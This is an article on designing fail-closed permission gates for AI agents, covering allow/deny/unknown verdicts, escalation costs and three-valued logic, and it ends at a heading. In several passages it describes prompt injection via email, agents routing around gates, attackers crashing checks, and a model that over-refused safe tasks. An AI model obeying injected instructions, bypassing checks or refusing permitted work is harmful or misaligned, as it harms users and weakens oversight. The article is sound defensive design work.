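# Fail-closed permission checks for AI agents: combining allow, deny and unknown

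## Permission gates, verdicts and failing closed

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that can run commands, send messages, edit files or move money. A permission gate sits between the model and that software. It runs checks on each action the model proposes, combines their results, and either lets the action run or holds it back. Most proposals are easy to judge, but the gate's design matters when no rule mentions the action, a check breaks halfway, or one check permits what another forbids. A gate fails closed if it withholds the action when a check errors, times out or lacks information, and fails open if it lets the action run in those cases.

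### From a tool call to an action

A language model by itself only produces text. Developers connect it to other systems through tool calls, which *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes as structured requests to execute a named function with specific parameters. In the API for Anthropic's Claude models, the response contains the name of a tool and a set of arguments, and for most tools the developer's own application then extracts the arguments and runs the operation. The permission gate runs after the model requests a call and before the application executes it.

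Take an office agent with access to a company's files and its mail. Someone in the finance department tells it to send the quarterly forecast to the company's outside auditor. The model's output names a function for sending email and supplies a recipient, a subject line and an attachment. Three checks apply:

- The recipient list holds the outside addresses to which staff may write, and a few to which they may not.
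- The data classification check looks up the file's label in a separate service. Confidential files stay inside the company.
- The daily sending limit stops the agent after 20 outside emails.

A check is one test of a proposed action. A rule is the written condition behind it, such as "confidential files stay inside the company". Some checks have many rules, while the sending limit needs only one number. Each check returns a verdict, which for now is either allow or deny. The gate combines the verdicts into a policy decision on the whole action. Enforcement puts that decision into effect; here, the application hands the message to the mail server only after an allow.

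Even a correct deny won't stop the agent from sending the forecast if it also has a command line and the mail password, because it can use another program. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) closes that route by making the program that executes actions reject any request without a signed token, which the gate issues for one exact action. In Fatmi's own single-machine test, none of 10,000 direct calls that skipped the gate succeeded. An ordinary mail server would still accept anyone with the password, because it isn't built to demand the token.

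### Why the gate sits outside the model

The simplest gate is a sentence in the model's instructions, such as "Do not send confidential files outside the company." Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that such a sentence cannot count as enforcement. They say the model may propose an action, but only an independent control can refuse it and leave evidence of the refusal. They grant that training makes models less likely to propose unauthorised actions, but it does not rule them out. The model also reads everything in its context as one stream of text, so an email in the inbox can carry its own instructions ("forward the forecast to this address"), an attack known as prompt injection.

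A small failure rate offers little protection here because the attacker can try again. If hostile text works in 2 per cent of attempts, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent.

Uchibeke reports a live test with a $5,000 bounty, which produced 4,437 authorisation decisions over 1,151 sessions. Under a permissive policy, attackers persuaded the model 74.6 per cent of the time. Under a restrictive one, a comparable group of attackers failed in all 879 attempts. Uchibeke also wrote the specification under test, and the restrictive policy stopped every attempt because its rules happened to cover what the attackers wanted. Still, the attackers' success rate under the permissive policy suggests that leaving the decision to the model is risky.

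Placing the gate outside the model also prevents the model from changing the rules. *aiAuthZ* (2026) puts the policy and the keys on a different machine from the agent, so that an agent under hostile influence cannot add a stranger to the recipient list. However, Surapani and colleagues find that a gate close to the model has the most information about the task but the least power to block actions, and that the reverse is true of a gate close to the resource. In the email example, a guard inside the agent's framework has access to the finance department's original request, but a call that takes another path bypasses it. The mail server can stop every message that passes through it but often has no information beyond the account that logged in. A sandbox, which confines the agent's access to files and networks, can block a destructive command but has no basis for judging whether this auditor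 should get this file. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) makes the general point that the position of enforcement determines which operations are visible and which effects it can block.

### Default deny, failing closed and deny dominates

People often run three ideas together when they call a gate cautious.

Default deny refuses any action that no rule covers. If the auditor's new address is not on the recipient list, for example, every check works as intended and the gate refuses the email because no rule permits it.

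A gate fails closed if it blocks an action when one of its checks breaks. For example, if the recipient's address is on the allowlist but the classification service times out before returning the file's label, the gate withholds the email.

Under the "deny dominates" rule, one deny makes the whole decision deny, whatever the other checks return. For example, if an agent tries to email a confidential file, the gate denies the request even if the address is allowed and the agent has emails left for the day.

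The gate blocks the email in all three cases, which is presumably why people confuse default deny, failing closed and deny dominates. They are separate settings, and a gate can have any one of them without the others. Suppose that a gate without default deny treats an unlisted address as allowed, a gate without failing closed skips a broken check and decides on the rest, and a gate without deny dominates lets the recipient list's allow override another check's deny, on the assumption that an approved partner may receive anything. In each column below, the checks not mentioned would all allow the email.

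| Gate | Address on no list | Classification service times out | File is confidential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default deny only | Refused | Sent | Sent |
| Failing closed only | Sent | Withheld | Sent |
| Deny dominates only | Sent | Sent | Refused |

The gate in the middle row fails closed, but it would send confidential files to listed partners even when every check was working.

Published designs keep the settings apart too. The algorithm in Uchibeke's specification, the Open Agent Passport, has separate lines that return deny when the agent's credential does not list the capability, when the gate finds no policy for a listed capability, and when any rule in the policy reports a violation. Uchibeke classes the missing policy as failing closed, though it could equally be called default deny. Operators may switch to failing open during development or migration, and the audit log records the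 change, but the rules still apply whenever the authorisation service is up. *aiAuthZ* applies a default to any tool the policy leaves out, and the shipped configuration sets that default to deny. Exceeding its separate rate limit turns an allow into a denial, whatever the default.

### Saltzer and Schroeder's principles

The reasoning behind default deny is much older than language models. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles, and permission gates rely heavily on two of them. One of the two, fail-safe defaults, is to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion", an idea they credit to E. Glaser in 1965. A later review, *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, illustrates it with a shop's emergency exit: outsiders cannot enter through it, and insiders may use it only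 in an emergency.

Saltzer and Schroeder's best argument for starting from no access is that people are more likely to notice mistakes. Somebody will eventually mistype an address. If the list names permitted recipients, the error blocks the auditor's email, the auditor complains, and the company fixes the entry. If the list names forbidden recipients, the error lets a forbidden address through, and nobody has any reason to look because the mail goes out as usual. Saltzer and Schroeder add that in a large system somebody will always have given some objects too little thought, so the default should be safe for those objects too.

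Strictly read, this is an argument for default deny and does not cover what to do when checks disagree. It comes closer to addressing failing closed, because the two authors apply the principle to a mechanism's internal workings as well as its outward behaviour. A gate that crashes halfway through its checks will refuse the email if its code starts from deny and changes to allow only after every check has returned, but will send it if its code starts from allow and looks for reasons to deny.

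The other principle, complete mediation, requires the system to check every access to every object for authority. Saltzer and Schroeder extend it to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, and they are wary of reusing earlier results to save time. If the company removes the audit firm from the list at noon, an allow issued at nine that morning should not authorise an email sent at four. Surapani and colleagues apply the principle to agents by authorising each tool call separately instead of granting broad access at the start of a session. Safe defaults depend on complete mediation, since a gate protects nothing on a path where it never runs. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder thought their principles served best as warnings rather than laws, and that a violation was a reason to review a design carefully.

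### Denial before the action and after it

Even a check that covers every call can come too late. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) distinguishes pre-action denial, which prevents an action from executing, from post-action denial, which lets the action execute but withholds the result. In the email example, post-action denial means that the mail server delivers the forecast before the check finds that the file was confidential. The software then hides the delivery receipt from the model, but the recipient still has the file. The agent, which receives an error message instead of a receipt, may well send a second copy.

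Withholding a result is useful when the action is a read. If the agent opens a confidential file and the software blanks out the contents, the text never enters the model's context. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore class post-action denial as redaction, and use only denial beforehand for enforcement on irreversible operations. However, some agent frameworks don't let outside code veto a call before it runs. Bhardwaj and colleagues' software library includes a table of the places where enforcement is impossible, because they reasonably expect users to misread "enforcement enabled" if it only means that results are withheld.

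The other after-the-fact remedy is to keep good records, which Saltzer and Schroeder discuss as "compromise recording." It works, for example, when an army learns that its tactical plan has leaked and draws up another, which makes the stolen copy worthless. A company can't make a leaked quarterly forecast worthless by writing a new one. It can use a log to find out whom to call, but not to get the attachment back. Saltzer and Schroeder also doubted that computer records would reliably reveal a breach, since a clever attacker can undo the traces.

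The tool call has to wait for the permission decision. In Uchibeke's implementation, the framework blocks until the decision arrives. The median delay over 1,000 measurements was 53 milliseconds, which is too short to notice when sending an email.

### When the classification service does not answer

Making the call wait is a problem when no answer comes. Suppose the auditor's address is on the list, the agent has sent 3 of its 20 emails, and the classification service times out. If the only verdicts are allow and deny, the classification check must return one of them. Allow would mean that the file is not confidential, which nobody has established. Deny is safer, but it would mean that the rules forbid this email, when the file may have a label that lets it go out. The auditor is still waiting for the file.

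The right way to handle a refused email depends on why the gate refused it. If the file is confidential, the refusal should stand, and no clerk should be able to override it. If the label is merely missing, it makes sense to try the service again in a minute, or to have someone who knows the file open it and decide. A gate that reports both cases as deny forces the company to use one procedure for both. If denials are final, every outage blocks legitimate mail with no way round. If staff may override them, a careless clerk can send out a confidential file.

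Asking the model for the missing label does not help either. Surapani and colleagues describe this problem in systems that base permission decisions on attributes such as a file's sensitivity. When the surrounding software cannot reliably supply the attribute, the system either refuses too much or relies on information from the model it is supposed to govern.

A check can return a third verdict, unknown, instead of being forced to choose between allow and deny. It does this when it can establish neither a permission nor a prohibition, for example because it timed out. The gate then holds the email and escalates the decision to a person or another authorised decider. This still fails closed, because the email isn't sent in the meantime. Unknown is more restrictive than allow but less restrictive than deny, so a deny from another check overrides it. If the agent had already used up its 20 emails,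 the gate would refuse this one outright, regardless of the label.

Current designs only partly separate denying a request from referring it to a person. Fatmi provides for denial or deferral when authorisation fails. In a worked example, a request to send an email is deferred, then denied under a tighter policy. All 200 forced timeouts and emergency stops in the accompanying test ended in "deny/defer", a combined category that does not show how many would have reached a person. Uchibeke's specification has an escalate decision for agents whose credentials require approval, but a missing policy still produces a plain deny, and the reference implementation did not yet include escalation.

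Bhardwaj and colleagues use a third state for measurement. They record an action as unevaluated when no verdict was reached, because counting it as either compliant or a violation distorts the statistics. Suppose that of 100 emails, 80 comply, 10 break a rule and 10 never get a label. The compliance rate is 90 per cent if the unlabelled emails count as compliant, 80 per cent if they count as violations, and about 89 per cent (80 of 90) if they are left out. Recording them separately keeps the records accurate but does not by itself bring the unlabelled emails to anyone's attention.

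The idea that some requests need a person's judgement is old. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines a "prescript" as a rule to follow before access that allows for human judgement about whether the access is needed. The specification of the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools, recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call. With only allow and deny, the gate gives that person no reason to look at one email rather than another. An unknown verdict points them to the forecast and shows that its label is missing.

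## When holding an action is the safer mistake

A gate that holds every email with a missing label will hold some that were allowed to be sent. Failing closed accepts this mistake to avoid the worse one of sending a confidential file outside the company. This is sensible as long as not acting does little damage. In safety engineering, a safe state is a condition in which equipment does no harm, such as a boiler with its burner off. Leaving an email unsent is normally safe too, even if the auditor is waiting for it.

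### Equipment that shuts down when its signal is lost

Refineries and chemical plants have shutdown systems in addition to their ordinary controls. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) describes them as sensors, programmable controllers and devices such as valves that detect a hazard and restore the safe state.

Many of these systems act by cutting power. For example, a spring pushes a fuel valve shut, while an electric current running through a pressure switch holds it open. If the pressure climbs too high, the switch cuts the current and the spring closes the valve. The same thing happens if a wire breaks or the power fails, so the designer doesn't have to foresee which of these will go wrong. Some private level crossings in Sweden work on the same principle. A lamp shines while no train is coming and goes out when one approaches, so a dead bulb also warns drivers.

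Kenexis' *Comparison of Voting Arrangements in SIS* (2018) calls the plant version "de-energize-to-trip", a trip being an automatic shutdown. This design fails dangerously if the switch's contacts weld together, because current then flows at any pressure and the valve stays open. Kenexis also classes this dangerous failure as covert, since nobody learns of it until the plant needs to shut down. A broken wire is a safe failure, and people notice it because the plant stops.

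A permission gate that waits for every check to return an allow will hold the action if a check times out. If the gate instead counts a timeout as an allow, the action goes ahead with no visible sign that the check never finished.

### Two-out-of-three voting

A plant that stops whenever one sensor fails may stop too often. Engineers therefore install several sensors and fix how many must vote for a shutdown before it happens. Kenexis compares four arrangements, starting from the same hypothetical sensor each time:

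| Votes needed to shut down | Chance of a missed trip when one is needed | Spurious trips, relative to one sensor |
|---|---|---|
| One of one | 3.3% | 1 |
| One of two | 0.14% | 2 |
| Two of two | 6.6% | about 1/1,550 |
| Two of three | 0.43% | about 1/520 |

When either of two sensors can trigger a shutdown, both must fail dangerously before the plant fails to shut down when it should, but a false alarm from either one stops production. When both must vote for a shutdown, one dangerous failure is enough to prevent it, but a single false alarm doesn't stop production. Requiring two votes of three tolerates one failure of either kind. *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification* describes how a failed unit affects this two-of-three vote. If the unit fails in the open position, it votes permanently for a shutdown, so only one of the other two needs to vote for it. If it fails in the closed position,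 it never votes for a shutdown, so both of the others must.

The last column is optimistic because it assumes that the sensors fail independently. *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) gives the spurious trip rate for two-out-of-three voting as 6(1 − β)²λ²T + βλ, where λ is the rate of spurious failures for one sensor, T is the repair time and β is the share of failures that affect all the sensors at once. Kenexis' ratio follows if β is zero and repairs take about 72 hours. If β is 5 per cent, spurious trips fall only to about a twentieth of the single-sensor rate. Three permission checks that all query the same classification service can also fail together. Redundancy can fail to prevent a shutdown for other reasons too. Reliabilityweb's *Why a Single Safety Controller Failure Triggered a Gas Turbine Trip* describes a turbine that shut down when only one of its three controllers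 failed.

Ye also says spurious trips are a safety problem as well as an expense. Operators lose trust in a system that keeps stopping the plant unnecessarily, and may bypass it. Each restart gives people another chance to make a mistake. IEC 61511, the process industry's standard for these systems, requires a stated maximum rate of spurious trips, which Ye says engineers often ignore.

For a permission gate, the counterpart of a missed trip is a false allow, in which an action gets through when the gate should have denied or escalated it. A spurious trip resembles a needless review, in which the gate escalates an action it could have allowed at once. The deny-dominates rule works like one-vote voting, so it keeps false allows low but causes more false alarms. The two-of-three arrangement doesn't carry over easily, because the sensors all measure the same pressure while the email checks test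 different things. Allows from the address and daily-count checks don't establish whether the file is confidential.

### An aircraft, a fire exit and an emergency call

An aircraft in flight has no safe stopped state because it needs its engines to stay in the air, so designers give it several engines with independent controls. Pilz, which makes safety controls, lists other ways to keep equipment working through a fault: voting to detect and switch off the faulty channel, keeping a backup running, or starting a backup quickly enough to take over. DGUV's *Safe drive controls using frequency inverters* (2019) calls disconnecting the motor the simplest way to protect a worker reaching into a factory machine, but notes that this is often impossible, for example when the job requires the machine to run.

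US workplace rules require fire exits to fail open. OSHA's *Design and Construction Requirements for Exit Routes* forbids any device on an exit door that could restrict emergency use if the device fails. Employees must always be able to open the door from the inside without a key. The rules do allow a panic bar that locks the door only from the outside, so the door can keep burglars out while still letting staff leave. A permission gate may likewise need different failure settings for different actions.

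Delaying an emergency call can do as much damage as refusing it. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026) recommends letting the strictest verdict decide only if wrongly choosing it does much less harm than wrongly choosing a looser one, and if the held action then goes to a person or a later step. It names a withheld emergency call as a case where the stricter outcome is harmful.

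Holding is usually the safer mistake for payments, because it delays a legitimate payment by a day, while releasing a fraudulent one loses the whole amount. Handschuh and colleagues report a hackathon team's test on 500 synthetic invoices, 300 of which the agent should not have paid. A language model alone paid 178 of the 300. Combining its verdict with code checks, and treating a failed model call as a hold, reduced that to zero. The combination held 7 of the 200 legitimate invoices, against 2 for the model alone. Five extra holds prevented 178 bad payments, so holding was the better choice unless delaying one legitimate invoice cost more than about 35 bad payments. However, the zero may overstate how well the design works. In a blind run before the team added further checks, the combination let through 29 of 600, and Handschuh and colleagues did not rerun either test.

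### What it costs to allow, deny or escalate

The same comparison shows when a third verdict is worth having. Let p be the chance that an action is harmful, H the cost of the harm, B the value lost by refusing a legitimate action and r the cost of one review. Assume for now that the reviewer is always right. The average costs are then:

- Allowing costs pH, because the harm occurs only if the action is harmful.
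- Denying costs (1 − p)B, because refusing a harmful action loses nothing.
- Escalating costs r, whatever p is.

Escalating has a lower expected loss than allowing if r < pH, which means p > r/H. It has a lower expected loss than denying if r < (1 − p)B, which means p < 1 − r/B. Escalating is therefore the best choice when p is between r/H and 1 − r/B.

Suppose that leaking a confidential file costs the company $1,000, refusing a legitimate email costs $20 and a clerk's review costs $2. The lower limit is 2/1,000 = 0.002, and the upper limit is 1 − 2/20 = 0.9. The company should send an email if the chance that it leaks a confidential file is below 1 in 500, refuse it if the chance is above 9 in 10, and have the clerk review everything in between.

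A gate with only allow and deny would switch between them at p = B/(H + B), or about 0.02. Either choice costs about $19.60 at that point and a review costs $2, so escalating saves the most there. If a review cost more than $19.60, escalating would never be the cheapest choice.

The company has to estimate p from past cases because an unknown verdict doesn't include it. If 3 of the last 100 emails with a missing label contained confidential files, p is about 0.03 for the next such email.

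### A reviewer who misses a tenth of harmful actions

Now suppose the clerk approves one in ten of the harmful emails. Escalating costs r + 0.1pH, because the company pays for the review and still suffers some of the harm. Setting this below the cost of denying gives r + 0.1pH < (1 − p)B, and rearranging gives

p < (B − r)/(B + 0.1H) = 18/120 = 0.15.

The upper limit has fallen from 0.9 to 0.15, while the lower limit has risen only slightly, from 0.002 to 0.0022. The table gives the average cost of each choice in dollars.

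| p | Allow | Deny | Escalate to a perfect reviewer | Escalate to one who misses a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 19.98 | 2 | 2.10 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 19.80 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 18 | 2 | 12 |
| 0.15 | 150 | 17 | 2 | 17 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 10 | 2 | 52 |
| 0.95 | 950 | 1 | 2 | 97 |

At p = 0.5, escalation is clearly the best choice if the reviewer is perfect, but with the fallible reviewer its expected loss is five times that of a plain refusal. Many doubtful emails should therefore never reach the clerk. If 40 of the last 100 unlabelled files from the legal department were confidential, the company would do better to write a rule that denies emails containing such files outright.

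The limit falls further as the stakes rise. If the harm costs $100,000 and the clerk still misses a tenth of harmful actions, the company should refuse anything with more than about a 0.2 per cent chance of being harmful. Sending the most serious decisions to a person helps only if that person rarely misses a harmful one, though the common instinct is to send them anyway.

These figures assume that p and the costs are known, that each email can be treated separately, that waiting adds no cost beyond r, and that the clerk approves every legitimate email. If the clerk also wrongly refuses a tenth of the legitimate emails, the band shrinks slightly, to between 0.004 and 0.14. The figures also assume a constant miss rate, though real reviewers may miss more when the queue is long.

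### Chow's reject rule

The calculation with a perfect reviewer is a version of Chow's 1970 result about classifiers that may decline to answer. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states it for two classes. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and declining has a loss of c, the classifier should decline whenever the probability of the positive class lies between c and 1 − c. With c = 0.2, it answers only when that probability is below 0.2 or above 0.8. Setting H = B = 1 and r = c in the email calculation gives the same band. The email band is lopsided because a leak is counted as 50 times as bad as a wrongful refusal.

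*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) later replaced the fixed penalty for declining with one that varies from case to case. A fallible reviewer can be seen this way too, because the penalty for review rises with p.

Chow also worked out how many errors each extra rejection prevents, which *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) explains with a curve of errors against rejections. The slope of the curve equals the rejection threshold. At a threshold of 0.2, borderline cases have a 20 per cent chance of error, so holding 100 more of them prevents about 20 errors. At 0.01, holding another 100 prevents only about one. A company that keeps lowering its threshold therefore prevents fewer errors with each additional action it holds for review.

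The rule depends on a good estimate of p. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that Chow assumed complete knowledge of the probabilities, and cites work by Fumera and colleagues showing that the rule performs poorly when the estimates are badly off. A gate can tolerate some error, since its decision depends only on which side of a limit an action falls. In the email example, mistaking a p of 0.01 for 0.1 changes nothing, because the gate escalates either way. But if p is 0.05 and the estimate is 0.001, the gate sends emails at an average cost of $50 when a fallible review would have cost $7.

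*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) sets limits on the rejection rates, so it needs neither the probabilities nor the costs. A company that can't say what a leak would cost may find it easier to start from the number of emails its clerk can review in a day.

### Half a database migration

Failing closed can cause harm when it holds an action in the middle of a sequence. Suppose an agent is changing how an online shop stores its customers' addresses. It has to take the site offline, move the addresses to a new table, update the shop's software to read from that table and bring the site back. After the second step, a permission check times out and the gate holds the third. The site stays offline, and its software still looks for addresses in the old table, which no longer has them, so customers can't buy anything.

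Waiting is now the largest cost. If the shop loses $50 a minute and a reviewer needs 20 minutes, a review costs $1,002 instead of $2. Denying is worse if the site then stays down for an hour while someone repairs it by hand. If the harm would cost H = $1,000, even an action certain to cause it would cost less than the review. But if the next step might destroy the customer records, at a cost of $100,000, a perfect review becomes worthwhile once the probability of harm, p, exceeds about 1 per cent. So neither failing open nor failing closed is right for every migration.

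It is better to avoid the choice. The shop is safe only before and after the migration, so the gate should run as many checks as it can before the agent starts. Machine builders similarly brake a motor under power and cut the current only after it has stopped. The agent also needs a tested way to undo the migration, and the gate must allow those commands even while a check is down, so that the outage doesn't block the repair.

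Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, propose a pause that blocks the next tool call without ending the task. Depending on what is missing, the agent asks for it, makes one limited check of the system's state, or hands the task to a person along with an account of what it has done. In the migration, the agent might check once whether the addresses have arrived in the new table.

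The paper tests this with seven models on 144 simulated scenarios in personnel work and server operations. Checks outside the model blocked 87.5 to 90.8 per cent of the hazardous actions and let 75 to 91.7 per cent of the safe ones finish. When the pausing policy was only in the prompt, GPT-4o completed 1 of the 24 safe tasks, compared with 19 when it had no such policy. The paper says that an agent that blocks every hazard by refusing everything "is not safe; it is broken." With only 24 safe tasks, each one changes the completion rate by about 4 percentage points, and the scores don't record the state of the database after a pause.

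The case for failing open is clearest when delay does most of the harm and a wrong action does little, the reverse of the confidential email example. Suppose an agent alerts the fire service when a building's sensors detect smoke. If 70 per cent of the alarms are false, a false call costs $200 and an unreported fire costs $100,000, then calling costs $140 on average and staying silent costs $30,000. If a five-minute review adds $5,000 to the damage from a real fire, escalating costs about $1,500 on average. The agent should call without waiting for review, even though most of its calls will be false alarms.

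A gate can fail open and still keep some of its checks. Handschuh and colleagues describe a "rule floor", in which the verdict of the fixed rules stands when a model call fails. They suggest it for cases where holding everything during an outage would do more harm than the actions the rules alone would miss, and want the outcome to record that the model was unavailable. Attackers would still have a reason to crash the screening model, since that turns off part of the gate. They gain less if the fire agent can send only a fixed message to a fixed number during an outage. A general permission to send messages would let them choose the recipient and the text.

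## Combining three verdicts by taking the strictest

If the classification service times out and the other two checks allow the auditor's email, the gate must combine two allows and an unknown into one verdict. The simplest safe rule is to take the strictest of the three, which here is unknown.

A little mathematics shows what a programmer can rely on when using this rule, such as when the gate may stop early. It also reveals a few cases where code that looks sensible sends an email it should have held.

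### Orders, joins and lattices

A partial order ranks things but may leave some pairs unranked. Formally, it is a relation, written ≤, with three properties:

- x ≤ x for every x.
- If x ≤ y and y ≤ x, then x and y are the same.
- If x ≤ y and y ≤ z, then x ≤ z.

Settings that control who may open a file can be partly ordered by strictness, where x ≤ y means that y is at least as strict as x. "Finance only" is stricter than "all staff". "Finance only" and "legal only" can't be ranked against each other, because each admits people the other excludes.

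An upper bound of a set of settings is any setting at least as strict as every member of the set. The join is the least upper bound, which is the loosest such setting. The join of "finance only" and "legal only" admits only people in both departments. The meet is the strictest setting that is at least as loose as every member. For the same two settings, it admits everyone in either department. A lattice is a partial order in which every two members have a join and a meet.

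The restrictiveness order on verdicts is simpler because any two verdicts can be compared. From least to most strict, they are allow, unknown and deny. The join of several verdicts is therefore the strictest of them. The table shows the join of any two.

| | Allow | Unknown | Deny |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Allow** | Allow | Unknown | Deny |
| **Unknown** | Unknown | Unknown | Deny |
| **Deny** | Deny | Deny | Deny |

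The definition of the join gives short proofs of the properties that a gate needs:

- **Order and repetition don't matter.** The join depends only on which verdicts are in the set.
- **Deny absorbs everything.** Only deny is as strict as deny, so it is the only upper bound of a set that contains it.
- **Adding a check never loosens the result.** Any upper bound of the larger set is also an upper bound of the smaller one, so the larger set's join is at least as strict.

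*One Gate Is Not Enough* (Besanson, 2026) proves the same properties for an order with five responses and confirms them with a program that ran 17,151 checks. The result assumes that no permission check alters the action. If a check changed an email, any earlier verdict would apply to a version that no longer exists.

The last property lets a system use an unreliable check safely. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a design for enforcing legal rules on agents, lets a machine-learning component deny an act, escalate it or require another approval, but never lets it turn a deny into an allow. Santra, Kirat and colleagues (2026) treat a language model the same way in *ACaM*, a tool that analyses an agent's code before deployment. Fixed rules and the model each label a data channel as public, internal or secret, and ACaM keeps the higher label, so a mistake by the model can raise the label set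 by the rules but not lower it.

The company could also have a language model check each attachment for confidential figures. A mistake by the model could not let through an email that another check would have stopped, but it could hold a legitimate one. If each of ten checks wrongly holds 1 per cent of legitimate emails, independently of the others, the gate holds 1 − 0.99¹⁰ of them, or nearly 10 per cent.

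### Kleene's strong conjunction

The logician Stephen Kleene arrived at the same table while studying functions whose computation may never finish. A statement about the output of such a function can be true, false or undefined. If allow stands for true, deny for false and unknown for undefined, the verdict table is the one for Kleene's strong conjunction, his version of "and". Conjunction fits the email example because the email may go out only if the address is permitted and the file is not confidential and the agent is within its limit.

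The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Valued Logic* assigns 1 to true, ½ to the third value and 0 to false, and defines "and" as the minimum. Lower values correspond to stricter verdicts, so the minimum is the strictest.

*Editorial Introduction* (Paoli and St. John, 2024) describes two conditions that Kleene placed on his truth tables. When every part is true or false, the table must agree with ordinary logic. The table must also be "regular", which means that if the whole has a settled value while one part is undefined, it must have that value whatever the part turns out to be.

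Under these conditions, unknown combined with deny can give deny, because the result would be deny whether the missing verdict was allow or deny. Unknown combined with allow must stay unknown, because the result would depend on the missing verdict. Kleene's strong tables give allow or deny wherever the conditions permit it. A gate that receives only the verdicts therefore can't escalate less often without guessing what a broken check would have returned.

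### Stopping at the first deny

Verdicts can also be ordered by how much information they contain. Unknown ranks below both allow and deny, because it can become either one when the check gets more information. Allow and deny are unranked relative to each other, and they have no join because none of the three verdicts contains more information than both. Belnap's four-valued logic adds a value for "both", which is their join.

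Resolving an unknown never changes a combined verdict of allow or deny. If the combined verdict is deny, at least one check returned deny, and the verdict stays deny whatever the other checks return. If the combined verdict is allow, every check returned allow, so no unknowns remain.

The gate can therefore stop at the first deny. If the agent has already sent 20 emails, the gate can refuse the next one without waiting for the file's label. Two allows aren't enough to send an email, because the remaining check may still return deny. The Open Logic Project, an open logic textbook, explains the strong tables through parallel computations, which can stop as soon as one result decides the outcome. A gate that runs its checks one after another may have to wait longer. If the classification check runs first and takes 30 seconds to time out, an email over the limit isn't refused until those 30 seconds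 have passed.

Santra and colleagues rely on the same property in ACaM, which records whether a tool has a given capability as yes, no or unknown. In one example, a news tool stores a secret token in shared memory, and a second tool sends that memory's contents to an outside server. Whether the second tool leaks a secret depends on what the first one stored, so ACaM records a condition and settles it later. Settled values never change, so the analysis must eventually stop, and later findings can't contradict earlier ones. ACaM marks any condition still open at the end as unknown, along with any code it can't analyse.

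Returning deny for a missing answer breaks this guarantee. Uchibeke's specification returns deny when a policy is unavailable, and the same request may be allowed once the policy is back. *Learning Attribute-Based and Relationship-Based Access Control Policies with Unknown Values* (2020) infers rules from example decisions, and it has to exclude records in which a missing label means deny and a public label means allow. No formula in Kleene's logic fits such a record, because every formula in that logic preserves the information order.

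If losing information changes a settled verdict, it should change it to unknown. Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026) claim that removing evidence cannot create a new allow in *VeriWeave Govern*, a gate that can require supporting documents. That is true if the gate judges each document separately, but VeriWeave also checks for contradictions between them. Suppose one record describes the forecast as public, another describes it as confidential, and the gate rejects the first because of the second. An agent could then get its email allowed by leaving out the second record. The claim therefore also requires that the agent can't choose which contradictory records the gate receives.

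### When the set of checks is empty

The join of no verdicts is allow. Every verdict is an upper bound of the empty set, because the set has no member that could be stricter, and allow is the least of these bounds. Programming languages follow the same convention. In Python, for example, `all([])` returns `True`.

Suppose the gate's configuration file fails to load, leaving the gate with an empty list of checks. Code that tests whether every check allowed the email then returns true, and the forecast goes out unchecked. An error handler would not catch this because nothing has crashed.

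The remedy is a separate clause that returns unknown for an empty set. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues include one in VeriWeave, where an action that matches no rule goes to review. With this clause, adding a check never loosens the result, with one exception. If there were no checks before and the new one allows the action, the result changes from unknown to allow. This is usually what the administrator wants, but a broad new rule such as "staff may email partners" can remove many unfamiliar actions from review at once. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues' proposition is only that further rules cannot loosen the result once a rule denies an action, so the exception does not affect it.

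The clause for an empty set of verdicts does not help if only some of the checks are missing. If the classification check fails to load and the other two return allow, the set isn't empty and the gate sends the confidential forecast. The gate needs a list of the checks that each action requires, and must record unknown for any listed check that returns no verdict. The list should not come from the same file as the checks, because one failure could then remove both.

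### When a broken check hides a prohibition

Kleene also defined weak tables, in which the undefined value occurs as often as his conditions permit. For "and", the weak and strong tables differ only when one verdict is unknown and the other is deny. The strong table then gives deny, and the weak one gives unknown.

Weak conjunction is also a join, but under a different order, which runs from allow to deny to unknown. A gate that ranks unknown as the strictest verdict returns unknown instead of deny when one check prohibits an action and another check breaks. Somebody might choose this order because a broken check sounds like the most serious problem a gate can have.

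Suppose the agent has reached its limit of 20 emails and the classification service times out. The gate refuses the next email under the strong table but escalates it under the weak one, and a clerk who sees only the missing label may open the file, find nothing confidential and approve the email despite the limit. If the service had recovered before the clerk answered, the verdict would have become deny. An attacker who can crash one check could use the weak table to send any forbidden email to review. A clerk who approves one harmful email in ten would then let through a tenth of the emails that the gate should have refused.

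Programmers can implement weak conjunction by accident. If one error handler surrounds the whole loop of checks and returns unknown, a crash in the classification check ends the loop before it reaches the sending limit. The handler needs to be inside the loop, so that each failure affects only one verdict.

The weak tables make more sense for their traditional use in logic. Paoli and St. John list readings of the third value such as "meaningless" and "off-topic". A sentence with a meaningless part is arguably meaningless as a whole, but a timeout in the classification service does not make the sending limit meaningless.

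Some access-control languages mix the tables. *PTaCL* (2011) uses weak "and" with strong "or" in the conditions that decide whether a policy applies to a request. As a result, two administrators could write the same rule in different forms and get different results during an outage. In ordinary logic, "not (internal and recent)" means the same as "not internal, or not recent". Suppose a file is not internal, its date is missing, and "not" leaves unknown unchanged. The first version is unknown because weak "and" is unknown whenever either part is. The second is true because "not internal" is true, and strong "or" needs only one true part.

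*Automated Certification of Authorisation Policy Resistance* (2013) describes a set of operators that can build any three-valued table. This gives policy writers more freedom, but they lose the guarantee that more information never reverses a settled result, because one of these tables turns unknown into deny.

### When two rules cover every possibility

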